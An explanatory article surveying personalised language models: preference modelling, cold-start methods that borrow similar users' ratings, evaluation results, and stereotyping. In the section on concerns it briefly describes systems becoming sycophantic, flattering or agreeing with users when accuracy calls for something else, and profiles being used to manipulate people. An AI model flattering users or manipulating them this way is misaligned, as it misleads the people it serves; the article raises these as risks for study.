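# Risks of personalised language models: predicting preferences from similar users, filter bubbles, privacy and manipulation

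## What it means to fit a language model's answers to a person

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer requests. A personalised language model bases its answers on who is asking as well as what they ask. Two people can type the same question and get different answers because the system holds different information about each of them.

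Researchers call this personalised generation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era*, describe it as combining the user's instruction with material about the user. That material may be a list of attributes (age, occupation, location), documents the person has written, or a record of clicks, likes and purchases. Whatever of this material a system keeps and uses about one person is that person's user profile. The goal is an old one; Dudy, Bedrick and Webber (2021), in *Refocusing on Relevance*, cite work from 1979 on modelling the users of language systems and complain that their field had since neglected the subject.

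### One set of ratings for everybody

A general assistant gets its style of answering from ratings. A rater sees a request with two candidate answers, A and B, and marks the better one. Many raters do this for many requests, and the company pools the results. From these pooled preferences engineers fit a preference model (a "reward model", when they use it in training), which gives any answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and ratings is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

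P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x,B) − r(x,A)))

Engineers then adjust the assistant's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes, so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Xu and colleagues also describe a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights using the rated pairs, without a separate preference model.

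The score r(x, y) depends on the request and the answer, but not on who is asking. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to some request and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. The best-fitting scores put the blunt answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This small difference fairly reflects the raters' disagreement, but training amplifies it. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original model, with weight β. Its solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. If β is 0.1 and the original model gave both answers equal odds, the trained model produces the blunt answer about 98 times in 100. The 40 per cent who prefer a gentle answer therefore get the blunt one almost every time, even though every rating was recorded correctly.

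Real training is more complicated than this, and a user who writes "please be gentle" in the request will usually get a gentle answer. But a user who doesn't ask gets roughly the same answer as everyone else. Dudy and colleagues described a similar effect before chat assistants became common. They argued that when designers assume one right output for each input, a statistical model tends towards whatever was most common in its training data, as when translation systems default to the masculine in languages that mark gender.

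### Three places where the user comes in

An unpersonalised assistant computes its answer y from the request x alone, or y = LLM(x). Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, write the personalised case as y = LLM(x, U, M), where U is a compact description of the user and M is a memory built from past conversations. This formula best fits the most common method of personalisation, which gives the model U and M as extra text along with the request.

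That route is the prompt. The extra text may be standing instructions the user wrote once, notes the system made during earlier chats, or retrieved history. To retrieve history, the system searches the user's stored records for passages related to the current request and copies the best matches into the prompt. Claude's search of past chats works this way, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The model's weights stay the same for everybody, so a user can in principle read everything that makes their answers different from a stranger's, and a note stops affecting the answer once it drops out of the prompt.

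Engineers can also store information about the user in the model's weights by training it further on that person's writing or ratings. They adjust either all the weights or, to save computation, a small added set that belongs to that user. The model can then personalise its answer to a request that contains no information about the user. However, each person needs a separate set of weights, and nobody can tell what those weights encode by inspecting them. Luo and colleagues add that further training on a user's data, even harmless data, can weaken the general model's safety training.

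Finally, a system can fit its answers to a person by choosing among candidates. The shared model writes several answers, a preference model fitted to this user scores each one, and the system sends the one with the highest score r_u(x, y). Xu and colleagues note that picking from ready-made responses has a long history in search, while fitting newly written text to a person has been studied less. Fitting the preference model to one user is difficult because one person rarely supplies enough ratings to do so from scratch, least of all a new user (the cold start problem). Many methods therefore borrow peer data, the choices and ratings of similar people. Selection is also limited by what the shared model writes. At the odds in the example above, a batch of eight candidates would contain at least one gentle answer only about one time in eight.

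### Stated, remembered, predicted, inferred

How information reaches the model is separate from what kind of information it is. People confuse four kinds of personalisation that should be kept distinct, as one example shows. A user in Bristol writes, "I've been offered a job in Leeds at a fifth more pay. Should I take it?" An unpersonalised assistant would go through salary, living costs, prospects and family, and let the user weigh them.

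If a user once wrote, "Give me your recommendation first, and keep it short," an assistant that now opens with a recommendation is following a stated preference. Stated preferences can also concern substance, such as "I won't live more than an hour from my mother." They are the easiest kind to check, since anyone can compare the answer with the user's own words. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's memory, describes a test of whether meal suggestions leave out meat when a user has said that they are vegetarian.

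Unlike a wish, a remembered fact leaves open how much it should count. In March the user mentioned that their partner teaches at a Bristol school, so the answer now raises the question of moving in the middle of a school year. Facts also go out of date. OpenAI describes a user who, back home in California after a trip, asked for a takeaway that was still open and got a list of all-night places in Singapore. The advice about Leeds would be wrong in the same way if the partner had left the school in June.

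The user has never said how they rank security against pay. But in earlier chats they preferred cautious answers about money, and users with similar histories liked answers that focused on job security. An assistant that therefore concentrates on the Leeds firm's finances is predicting an unstated preference. The user has said nothing to check this guess against, and as Xu and colleagues say of personalised text in general, only the person concerned can judge whether it fits. A preference model also estimates only which *answer* the user would rate highly, and that answer may not recommend the job they would be glad to have taken.

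Now suppose that the user who wants career advice has spent some weeks asking about prenatal vitamins and morning sickness. The system infers a trait, that they are pregnant, and adds a paragraph on parental leave. This is inferred information, meaning that the user never disclosed it, and whether it is true does not depend on what they like. It may be correct and useful but still unwelcome, and it would interest many people besides the user.

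Luo and colleagues distinguish explicit characteristics, which the user provides, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour. This distinction matters for consent, but it does not separate what users want from facts about them, and some difficult cases come from confusing the two. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a man who appears in hundreds of photographs at a golf course. The assistant may conclude that he loves golf, when what he loves is his son, who plays. It would then have inferred a wrong preference from accurate photographs. OpenAI classes "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference, reasoning that the user will want local suggestions. The statement is better described as a remembered fact from which the system predicts a preference. Such a prediction is usually safe, but it would fail a user who lives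 in Bristol and, on one occasion, needs information about Leeds.

### What the main assistants do in late 2026

Most of the personalisation the companies describe works through the prompt. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mainly when given a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025, according to OpenAI, the company added a background process that draws notes from the whole chat history without being asked. It rebuilt memory around that process in 2026, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once the date has passed. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it saves notes by topic during the conversation and leaves out sensitive topics unless the user opts in, and Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating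 longer tasks, uses the same notes. Gemini also uses past chats, and Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, reports that users can now view and edit a summary of what it has kept.

Connected accounts give a language model far more information about people than what they type into a chat. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes the company's products as progressing from looking something up in one app on request, to using past chats, to combining information from several apps. Google launched the combined version, Personal Intelligence, in the United States in January 2026, off by default. The apps now include Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Wallet. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company uses people's photographs, depending on their settings, to infer their interests, their relationships to the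 people pictured, and where they have been. On 23 November, Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced that users could opt in to connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, the conversational side of Google Search. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, reported that Wallet came first, with the others due within weeks.

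ChatGPT has moved the same way. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), its default model has drawn since May on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connects it, Gmail. OpenAI was also adding a control that shows some of the context behind a personalised answer. Users in the United States can link bank accounts, and ChatGPT has a section for health records. From 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT can by default use data from new health connections where relevant without asking each time. OpenAI gave as its reason that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen this setting.

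The newest products are personal agents, which act for the user between conversations. OpenAI introduced its "dots" on 29 September, initially for its more expensive plans. Each has its own cloud computer, and since late October some have been able to text their users unprompted. Thurrott reported that Google has a background agent called Spark and a Daily Brief that it compiles from Gmail and Calendar. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta (2026) advertises that Muse acts on details a person mentioned only once, and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. A wrong guess about an unstated preference can do more than slant an agent's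 answer, because the agent may already have acted on the guess, for example by writing to a company.

All of this is optional to some degree. ChatGPT and Gemini have temporary chats that can run without personalisation, and Claude has incognito chats that stay out of its memory.

### Why people want it, and what they fear

Personalisation is useful because people who ask the same question may need different answers. Dudy and colleagues give the example of "how to put out a fire". Someone standing over burning fat needs one short command, while a parent at the dinner table with curious children wants an explanation. A child needs simpler sentences than an adult does, and an assistant that keeps to the reading level, format or language a person can manage can help people who could not use the standard answer. People also have different values, and an averaged answer, however careful, will not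 give the 40 per cent in the earlier example what they want. Personalisation can also spare users irrelevant detail. In an example from OpenAI, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, the assistant gives a long checklist of compatibility rules. With memory, it recommends a trigger that fits the camera housing and flash he already owns. Luo and colleagues argue that personalisation also improves safety, since guidance on a drug dose may suit one reader and endanger another. They cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which supplying the user's context raised safety scores by 43.2 per cent. Some of these gains need no stored profile, because an assistant can ask for the information it needs. Dudy and colleagues also give the example of "How to drill a hole in the wall?", which an assistant cannot answer well until it knows what the wall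 is made of.

The methods used to personalise answers also raise concerns. A system that predicts a person's wishes from those of similar people may stereotype that person. A system that aims for answers the user will like may become sycophantic, agreeing or flattering when accuracy or the user's interests call for something else. Text written to suit one reader may narrow what that reader comes across, creating a filter bubble. Notes and inferences about a user may reach people the user would not have shared them with. People whose ratings and conversations are used to make predictions about others may also lose privacy. A detailed picture of someone may help whoever controls the system to manipulate them by bypassing their judgement. A system that keeps adjusting to a person's preferences may also change those preferences over time.

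## Predicting one person's preferences from similar people

According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a general preference model learns from thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. An individual supplies only a handful. In PRISM, a public dataset that several of the studies below use, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated language models' answers during 8,011 live conversations. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) set aside half of each person's PRISM conversations for testing, which left about four examples per person to learn from.

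### The cold start problem

A new user has given the model no information about their preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, give the example of two people who ask how best to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, and the other is a patient who wants plain instructions, but neither mentions any of this. The same problem arises when users with long histories ask about a new subject, because two years of conversations about cooking reveal little about how someone would like a medical result explained.

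People have limited patience for an assistant's questions about their preferences, and most of those questions are about things they don't care about. In the tasks that Bose, Li and colleagues used, 20 to 30 features of an answer might matter, such as its level of detail, use of analogies and tone, but each simulated user cared about only two to four of them.

Other people's data help predict one person's preferences because preferences are often correlated. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so a reply about detail is also evidence about examples. CAPE, a system built by Bose, Li and colleagues, learns such correlations from the complete preference profiles of many users. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their profile. In tests with simulated users, the resulting answers matched the user's preferences 80.8 per cent of the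 time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a model that had learned by trial and error which questions to ask. That model has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while the part of CAPE that predicts preferences has about 12,000.

Knowing which tastes tend to occur together seems to matter more than model size for predicting one person's preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, a 20-billion-parameter preference model predicted individual tastes less well than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on all three scores.

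Online shops and video services have long used the same method, called collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. It works only if tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns and a few choices are enough to show which patterns a person follows.

### From scores to probabilities

The methods below mostly use Bradley and Terry's formula from the previous section, but with separate scores for each person. If r_u(x, a) is the score that user u would give answer a to request x, then

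P(u prefers a to b) = σ(r_u(x, a) − r_u(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin, so adding ten points to all of a user's scores does not change it. A margin of 0 gives 50 per cent, +1 gives 73 per cent, +2 gives 88 per cent and −1 gives 27 per cent.

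The scores can't be observed, so a training program estimates them from the recorded choices. It looks for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible by minimising the total penalty, where the penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the user chose a, the penalty is 0.13 when the model had a margin of +2 for a, and 2.13 when the margin was −2. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the total, and the program corrects them first.

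Leaving u out of the formula gives the pooled model, whose scores reproduce the raters' vote, as in the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that this model's predictions are less accurate for a minority than for the majority. Suppose 90 per cent of raters always prefer a and the other 10 per cent always prefer b. The model then predicts a 90 per cent chance that any given person prefers a, which is off by 10 points for the majority and 90 points for the minority. The minority's error grows as the majority gets larger.

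A few of a user's own choices greatly improved a model's predictions in a toy simulation. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) simulated users choosing between numbers from 0 to 1, which stood in for answers. All the users preferred larger numbers up to 0.5, but above 0.5 half preferred larger numbers and half preferred smaller ones. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices gave all the numbers above 0.5 about the same score and predicted roughly 75 per cent of choices correctly. A model that also received some of the user's own choices reached 80.0 per cent after one choice, 93.6 per cent after five and 97.2 per cent after ten. It learned this fast because there were only two kinds of user and both chose consistently, whereas real people vary more and contradict themselves.

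### Weighted mixtures of shared scoring functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues start from the table a film service might keep, with a row for each user, a column for each film and a score in each cell. Most cells are empty. If tastes follow a few patterns, the service can fill the gaps by describing each film with a few numbers and each user with a matching set of weights. A similar table for a language model would need a column for every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of at least 32,000 fragments and texts that can be thousands of fragments long, there are too many to list. The researchers' method, LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), replaces the columns with functions that can score any text, including new text.

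LoRe passes the request and the answer through an existing preference model and takes the 4,096 numbers which that model computes just before its final score. A learned matrix condenses these into a short list, R₁ to R_B, and each entry is the verdict of one shared scoring function. Every user has B weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The user's own score is the weighted sum

r_u(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y).

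Training fits the matrix and all users' weights together. For a new user, the program keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only that person's B weights. A few comparisons are enough, because the other users' data have already determined which few dimensions of taste to measure.

Suppose there are two functions, R₁, which rewards thoroughness, and R₂, which rewards warmth. A thorough but cool answer scores (2, 0) and a brief, warm one scores (0, 1). For a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the thorough answer has a margin of 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, and the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that the user prefers it. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the margin is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

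The functions come without labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers that each function scored highest and lowest and asked it to suggest one. GPT-4 gave descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". When the data came from simulated users whose traits the researchers had chosen, some of the labels closely resembled those traits.

Their own method, reward factorisation, uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights, so it can represent a user who dislikes what a function rewards. It also chooses which questions to ask. After each reply, the program finds the best estimate of the user's weights and a range of other weights that still fit the replies. It then shows the user the pair of answers for which the predicted preference varies most across those weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and 10 to 20 questions were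 enough to determine a user's weights. The language model stays the same. The fitted score is used while the model answers, for instance to pick the best of several candidates.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this on 28 human volunteers, showing each of them 30 requests with two possible answers. The program learned each volunteer's preferences from their first 15 choices. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary reply and the other was a version of that reply adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers did not know when the test began. They preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57.4 to 76.6 per cent. The shared functions came entirely from simulated users, so they transferred to real people to some degree.

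It is unclear how much of the 67 per cent reflects individual preferences, because the alternative was always an unadapted answer. If most volunteers liked longer replies than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, an adaptation that made everybody's replies longer would also have won. The study could have separated individual preferences from shared ones by giving each volunteer some answers adapted to a different volunteer.

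### A learned vector placed before the request

Li and colleagues do without a separate scoring function and personalise the writing directly. Their method is P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation, the shortcut that adjusts an assistant on rated pairs. Each user gets a user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the person's tastes and lies close to the lists of people with similar tastes. In the version meant for large numbers of users, the embedding is

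e_u = V·w_u,

where V is a table of K shared vectors (10 or 100 in their tests) and w_u holds the user's K weights. If a user's weights are all zero except for a single one, the user belongs to one cluster. Otherwise the user is a blend of several. As in LoRe, everyone's data shape the shared vectors and only the weights belong to the individual.

A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers before it does anything else with it. P-DPO places the user's embedding in front of the request in that same form, as if it were about ten extra fragments. These fragments correspond to no words, so nobody can read them in the way a user can read a note in ChatGPT's memory. Training then adjusts the embeddings and the language model together. The Bradley-Terry formula is still at work, with the score of an answer now defined as

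r_u(x, y) = β log [π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the personalised model writes y, π₀ is the probability that the original model does, and β sets how far training may move the model from the original. An answer scores highly for a user if training has made the model more likely to write it for that user.

P-DPO trains on every recorded choice twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with a generic embedding, e₀, shared by all users. A newcomer gets e₀, and so receives roughly the answers that pooled training would have produced. Li and colleagues let newcomers add a written description of themselves, but P-DPO has no quick way to work out a newcomer's weights from a few choices. It helps people already in the training data but leaves the cold-start problem mostly unsolved.

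In one experiment, Li and colleagues took the ten most active annotators of a set of summaries and overwrote their actual choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. P-DPO learned the difference without any description of the users. It wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as the correct result, and mathematically it is, since the shortest possible text wins every comparison under the rule they had set. But a real reader who keeps picking the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The choices were consistent with wanting either a short summary or none, and optimising the predicted preference pushed the model to the extreme.

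The other tests used a language model as judge. With six artificial users, each defined by one stated taste such as conciseness, GPT-4 preferred P-DPO's answers to a pooled model's about 91 per cent of the time. When P-DPO used embeddings learned from PRISM's real ratings, GPT-4o played the part of 20 PRISM participants and preferred P-DPO in 62 to 66 per cent of 76 comparisons. Li and colleagues counted ties as wins for both sides, which raises such win rates, so the PRISM evidence is weaker than it looks.

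### A graph along which preferences spread

LoRe and P-DPO compare users only indirectly, through what they share. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) makes the connections explicit. Its system, collaborative preference learning, builds a network with a node for each user and each answer. When a user prefers answer A to answer B, it adds a positive link from the user to A and a negative link from the user to B.

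Every node starts with a random list of numbers. The program then recomputes each user's list from the lists of the answers they liked and the answers they rejected, using separate weights for the two groups. It recomputes each answer's list from its raters' lists in the same way and repeats both steps for several rounds. Information travels one link further each round, so two people who never rated the same answer can end up with similar lists if a third person's choices overlap with both of theirs. This is useful when each user has rated only a few of many thousands of answers. The program scores an answer for a user by taking the inner product of their two lists, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts the process until the scores fit the recorded choices.

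The network can score only the answers it contains. To score new text, Choi and colleagues train a preference model on top of a language model. They add one small set of weights for all users and eight alternative sets. The user's embedding determines which of the eight the model uses, and people with similar tastes tend to get the same set.

A newcomer who has made a few choices needs no further training. The program looks up users who liked at least one of the same answers and asks, for each of these peers, how probable the newcomer's choices would have been if the peer had made them. It then represents the newcomer by a weighted average of the peers' embeddings, with

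weight of peer p ∝ exp[(1/κ) × Σ log σ(m_p)],

where m_p is the peer's margin for the answer the newcomer chose over the one the newcomer rejected, the sum runs over all the newcomer's choices, and κ is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the best match dominates. The weights of all the peers add up to one.

Suppose a new user has made one choice between two replies about planning a holiday, preferring a to b. The program finds two peers who have liked a. Peer P has a margin of +2 for a over b. Peer Q liked a better than some third reply but has a margin of −1, which means Q would probably choose b over a. With κ set to 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the weights are proportional to σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−1) = 0.27. P's share of the total weight is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77 per cent, and Q's is about 23 per cent.

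The newcomer now asks about something unrelated, such as the meaning of a blood test, and the system must choose between explanations c and d. P's margin for c over d is +1.5 and Q's is −1.5. Because the score is an inner product, the blended user's margin is the same blend of the two margins: 0.77 × 1.5 − 0.23 × 1.5, or about 0.8. The logistic function turns this into 69 per cent. After one choice about a holiday, the system predicts with 69 per cent confidence how this person would like a blood test explained. (The arithmetic is exact for the network's own scores. The language model that scores new text does not combine embeddings so neatly, and there the result would be approximate.)

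A single click can change the prediction. If the newcomer had chosen b instead, P's share would have been 14 per cent, and the system would have predicted Q's preferred explanation with 75 per cent confidence. Three choices like the original one would have raised P's share to 97 per cent. Lowering the temperature also strengthens the match. At κ = 0.5, one such choice gives P a share of 91 per cent.

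At κ = 1 the weights match Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. They are the probabilities that the newcomer is a copy of P or a copy of Q, assuming that these are the only possibilities and were equally likely beforehand. This assumption is strong because the newcomer may share P's taste in holidays and Q's taste in medical explanations, and the calculation does not check whether the newcomer's agreement with P in one area extends to the other. The result is also always a blend of existing users, so the system cannot represent a taste outside their range, however many choices the newcomer makes.

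Choi and colleagues tested the system with 10,000 simulated users. In one setting, there were two groups of users, one that cared most about helpfulness and one that cared most about honesty, and each user supplied 8 comparisons. In another, there were four groups and each user supplied 16 comparisons. In further versions, 8 and 16 were the average numbers of comparisons per user. The researchers then added 100 new simulated users. With the smaller of two language models and exactly 8 or 16 comparisons per user, the system predicted 63.9 per cent of the new users' choices correctly in the two-group setting, compared with 62.8 per cent for a pooled model. With four groups, it predicted 61.6 per cent correctly, compared with 55.7 per cent for the pooled model. A model that knew everyone's group in advance did about as well, at 64.7 per cent with two groups and 61.3 per cent with four.

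With two groups, the overall gain was small because the groups agreed on many pairs, and a pooled model does well on those. On pairs that divided the groups, the pooled model got 49.9 per cent right, no better than chance, while Choi and colleagues' system came close to the model given the groups. Weighting the neighbours also helped. In the four-group setting, accuracy was 61.6 per cent with weighting and 59.9 per cent with a plain average of the same neighbours.

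Overall accuracy is still low, and another of their results suggests why. The network's own scores predicted users' unrecorded choices 85 to 90 per cent of the time for answers already in the network, but accuracy fell to the low sixties when a language model had to score answers outside it. The tests differ in other ways too, but working out which group a simulated user belongs to appears to be easier than judging how that group would react to a new piece of writing. A film service with a fixed catalogue seldom has to predict reactions to new material.

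### Looking up similar users

The simplest way to use similar people's preferences requires no new training. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) find people who resemble the user and copy some of the answers those people liked into the prompt so the language model can imitate them.

To create simulated users, Zollo and colleagues first collected 10,402 requests and had eight leading models of the time answer each one. They then scored the answers with ten existing preference models, which often rank answers differently. Each simulated user is a random set of weights on these ten models, and the user's favourite answer is the one with the highest weighted score. The researchers don't claim that these users behave much like people, but the users do disagree with each other more than those of a common alternative, in which a model plays people with given characteristics. The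 most popular answer won a majority of users for only about half the requests, compared with nearly 90 per cent with that alternative.

In the main test, 1,000 new users each arrived with five earlier requests and their favourite and least favourite answer to each. The requests were random, so they usually had nothing to do with the new question. A database held 50 such records for each of 10,000 historical users. For each new user, the program:

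1. turned every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and averaged the differences between liked and disliked answers to get an embedding for the user;
2. retrieved the 20 historical users whose embeddings pointed in the most similar direction;
3. searched those users' records for the three requests most like the new question;
4. put these requests and the answers their owners had liked into the prompt of a small model, Llama 3 8B, which wrote the reply.

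Borrowing from similar users did better than giving a model the user's own records in the same way, but only with the best of three methods of computing the embedding. Zollo and colleagues call the gain small.

A side experiment shows why they needed that comparison. When they put a user's *least* favourite answers into the prompt, labelled as favourites, the replies still scored higher than with no examples. All eight models that had written the examples were stronger than the small one imitating them, so any example helped it write better. If they had only compared borrowed examples with no examples, they would have attributed to personalisation an improvement that came from better models.

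This method puts a stranger's words, or at least answers a stranger received and liked, into another user's prompt, which raises a privacy question for the people in the database.

### From simulated users to real ones

Most of the impressive figures come from simulated users, who tend to have exactly the structure that the methods assume. LoRe, which models each user's preferences as a weighted sum of scoring functions, is the clearest case. Bose, Xiong and colleagues tested it on Zollo and colleagues' simulated users, whose preferences were each built as a weighted sum of ten scoring functions. In the most diverse population, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3 per cent of new users' choices after nine examples from each. This confirms that the method can recover such a structure where it exists, but only data on people's own choices can show whether human tastes have it.

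Bose, Xiong and colleagues also tested LoRe on choices by real people, taken from PRISM and from 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. LoRe again clearly beat the pooled model. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison while testing its own method. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of new users.

| Test | Users | Pooled model | LoRe |
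|---|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues' population, most diverse version | simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PRISM, original study | real | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, retest by Cai and colleagues | real | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Reddit summaries, original study | real | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, retest by Cai and colleagues | real | 67.8% | 68.6% |

When Cai and colleagues retested the method on PRISM, its ten-point advantage over the pooled model became a one-point deficit. They were promoting a rival method, so their result calls for some caution. But they used the same dataset, the same rule for dropping users with few conversations and the same family of preference models as the original study, and they also averaged over 20 random divisions of the users. None of the other personalised methods they retested on PRISM beat the pooled model by more than a fraction of a point. On the Reddit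 summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons instead of about three conversations, several of these methods had a small lead. It is therefore doubtful at present that peer data helps a real newcomer with very little history, but the benefit seems to grow as the newcomer supplies more.

Their own method, meta reward modelling, is designed to get more out of those few choices. It keeps the weighted sum of shared scoring functions, using just two of them, but also learns which weights a new user should start with. During training, the program treats each known user as if they were new. It starts from a common set of weights, adjusts them in one small step using a tenth of the user's choices, and checks how well the result predicts the other nine tenths. It then changes the common starting weights and the shared functions so that the same small step would have worked better. Repeating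 this over many users produces starting weights that need only a few choices to adapt to a new user. The program also puts more emphasis on users whose choices it still predicts badly after the adjustment, because it could otherwise improve its average performance by serving typical users and neglecting the rest.

Meta reward modelling improved slightly on competing methods. It correctly predicted 65.2 per cent of new users' choices on PRISM and 69.6 per cent on the Reddit summaries, a relative gain of about 1.5 per cent over the best competitor. Part of the gain came from using a newer preference model. With the older preference model, which most competitors used, it scored 64.9 per cent on PRISM, 0.7 points above the pooled model.

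These are all predictions of choices that people had already made between existing answers, so they do not show whether people prefer what a personalised assistant would write for them. Besides the results from the 28 volunteers, the best evidence on that comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tried P-DPO on 530 of the original PRISM participants and found only a marginal gain over pooled training.

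The predictions are also less accurate for some people than the averages suggest. For the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, meta reward modelling predicted only about 38 per cent of choices correctly, where guessing would get 50. Some of that shortfall is probably chance, because each person contributed only a few test conversations and some people would score low by bad luck. Giving extra weight to poorly predicted users raised the figure by less than one percentage point.

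## Stereotyping, and users who have few people like them

A system with little data about a user fills the gaps with data about other people. Stereotyping here means treating a person according to group statistics when evidence about that person is absent or points elsewhere. Suppose a woman of 71 asks an assistant how to set up a file server at home. People her age often prefer simple instructions, so the assistant leaves out the command-line steps. It has stereotyped her, and if her earlier chats show that she ran computer networks for thirty years, it has done so against the evidence. The same instructions might have suited another 71-year-old, so a stereotype can produce a good answer.

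Using a relevant fact that the user has stated is not stereotyping. If she gives her age and asks whether she still gets tax relief on pension contributions, the rules may depend on age. Inaccuracy is also distinct from stereotyping, even when it affects one group more than others. A model that has learned little about Kenyan tax law will answer questions about it badly whoever asks, and Kenyans will suffer most because they ask most often. To separate this from stereotyping, researchers keep the question fixed and change only who seems to be asking. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) counts a difference between answers as bias only if the user did not request it and it is irrelevant to the question.

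The argument that personalisation leads to harmful stereotyping has four steps:

1. When a system has little data about a person, it relies on the person's group.
2. The group's average is wrong for people who differ from it.
3. Those people therefore get worse answers.
4. They often cannot see why, so they cannot correct the mistake.

Step 2 is true by definition, though it matters more in some groups than in others. The other steps need evidence and a comparison with a pooled model, which might serve unusual people even worse.

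### How much weight the group gets

Statisticians have a standard way to combine a little evidence about a person with a lot of evidence about their group:

estimate = (n × the person's own average + k × the group's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of the person, and the group's average counts as much as k such observations. The best k is large when a person's choices are erratic and small when members of the group differ a lot from each other. With no observations of the person, the estimate is the group's average.

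Suppose the woman with the file server wants technical detail at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her age group averages 3, all users average 5, and k is 4. A pooled model always gives her 5, which is 3 points too low. A personalised system does worse at first because it starts at 3, which is 5 points too low. If her choices reveal her taste accurately, its estimate becomes better than the pooled model's after three choices and reaches 7 after sixteen.

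Her neighbour is also 71 and wants no technical detail. He is also unusual for his group, but the pooled model's prediction is off by 5 points for him and his group's average is off by only 3, so personalisation helps him from the start. The reply that pooled training also fails atypical users is therefore correct, but whether it fails them more than personalisation does depends on which way they differ from their group and how quickly the system learns from their own choices.

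Personalised preference models don't use exactly this formula, but they also rely on data from other people when they have little about a user. The group usually consists of people who made similar choices, whatever their age or race. That should help the network administrator, whose choices would soon separate her from most people of 71. It helps less for someone with a rare combination of tastes. In the formula, a person's own choices eventually outweigh the group's, but this never happens when a model represents the person as a blend of existing users, such as peers P and Q in the previous section.

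### The same question from different people

Most experiments concern cruder groups, such as race. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chat models to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some of their 120,000 synthetic requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning an organisation or pastime that the models associated with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race. Stating a race shifted the recommendations most. Mentioning an associated organisation or pastime had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had a minimal one.

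A user who writes "keep in mind" has asked the model to consider race, so that shift isn't stereotyping in itself. But some models gave even these users a caricature of their group. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 per cent of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained more than half. The four-step argument assumes that a system at least represents the group accurately, but when it doesn't, typical members are poorly served too.

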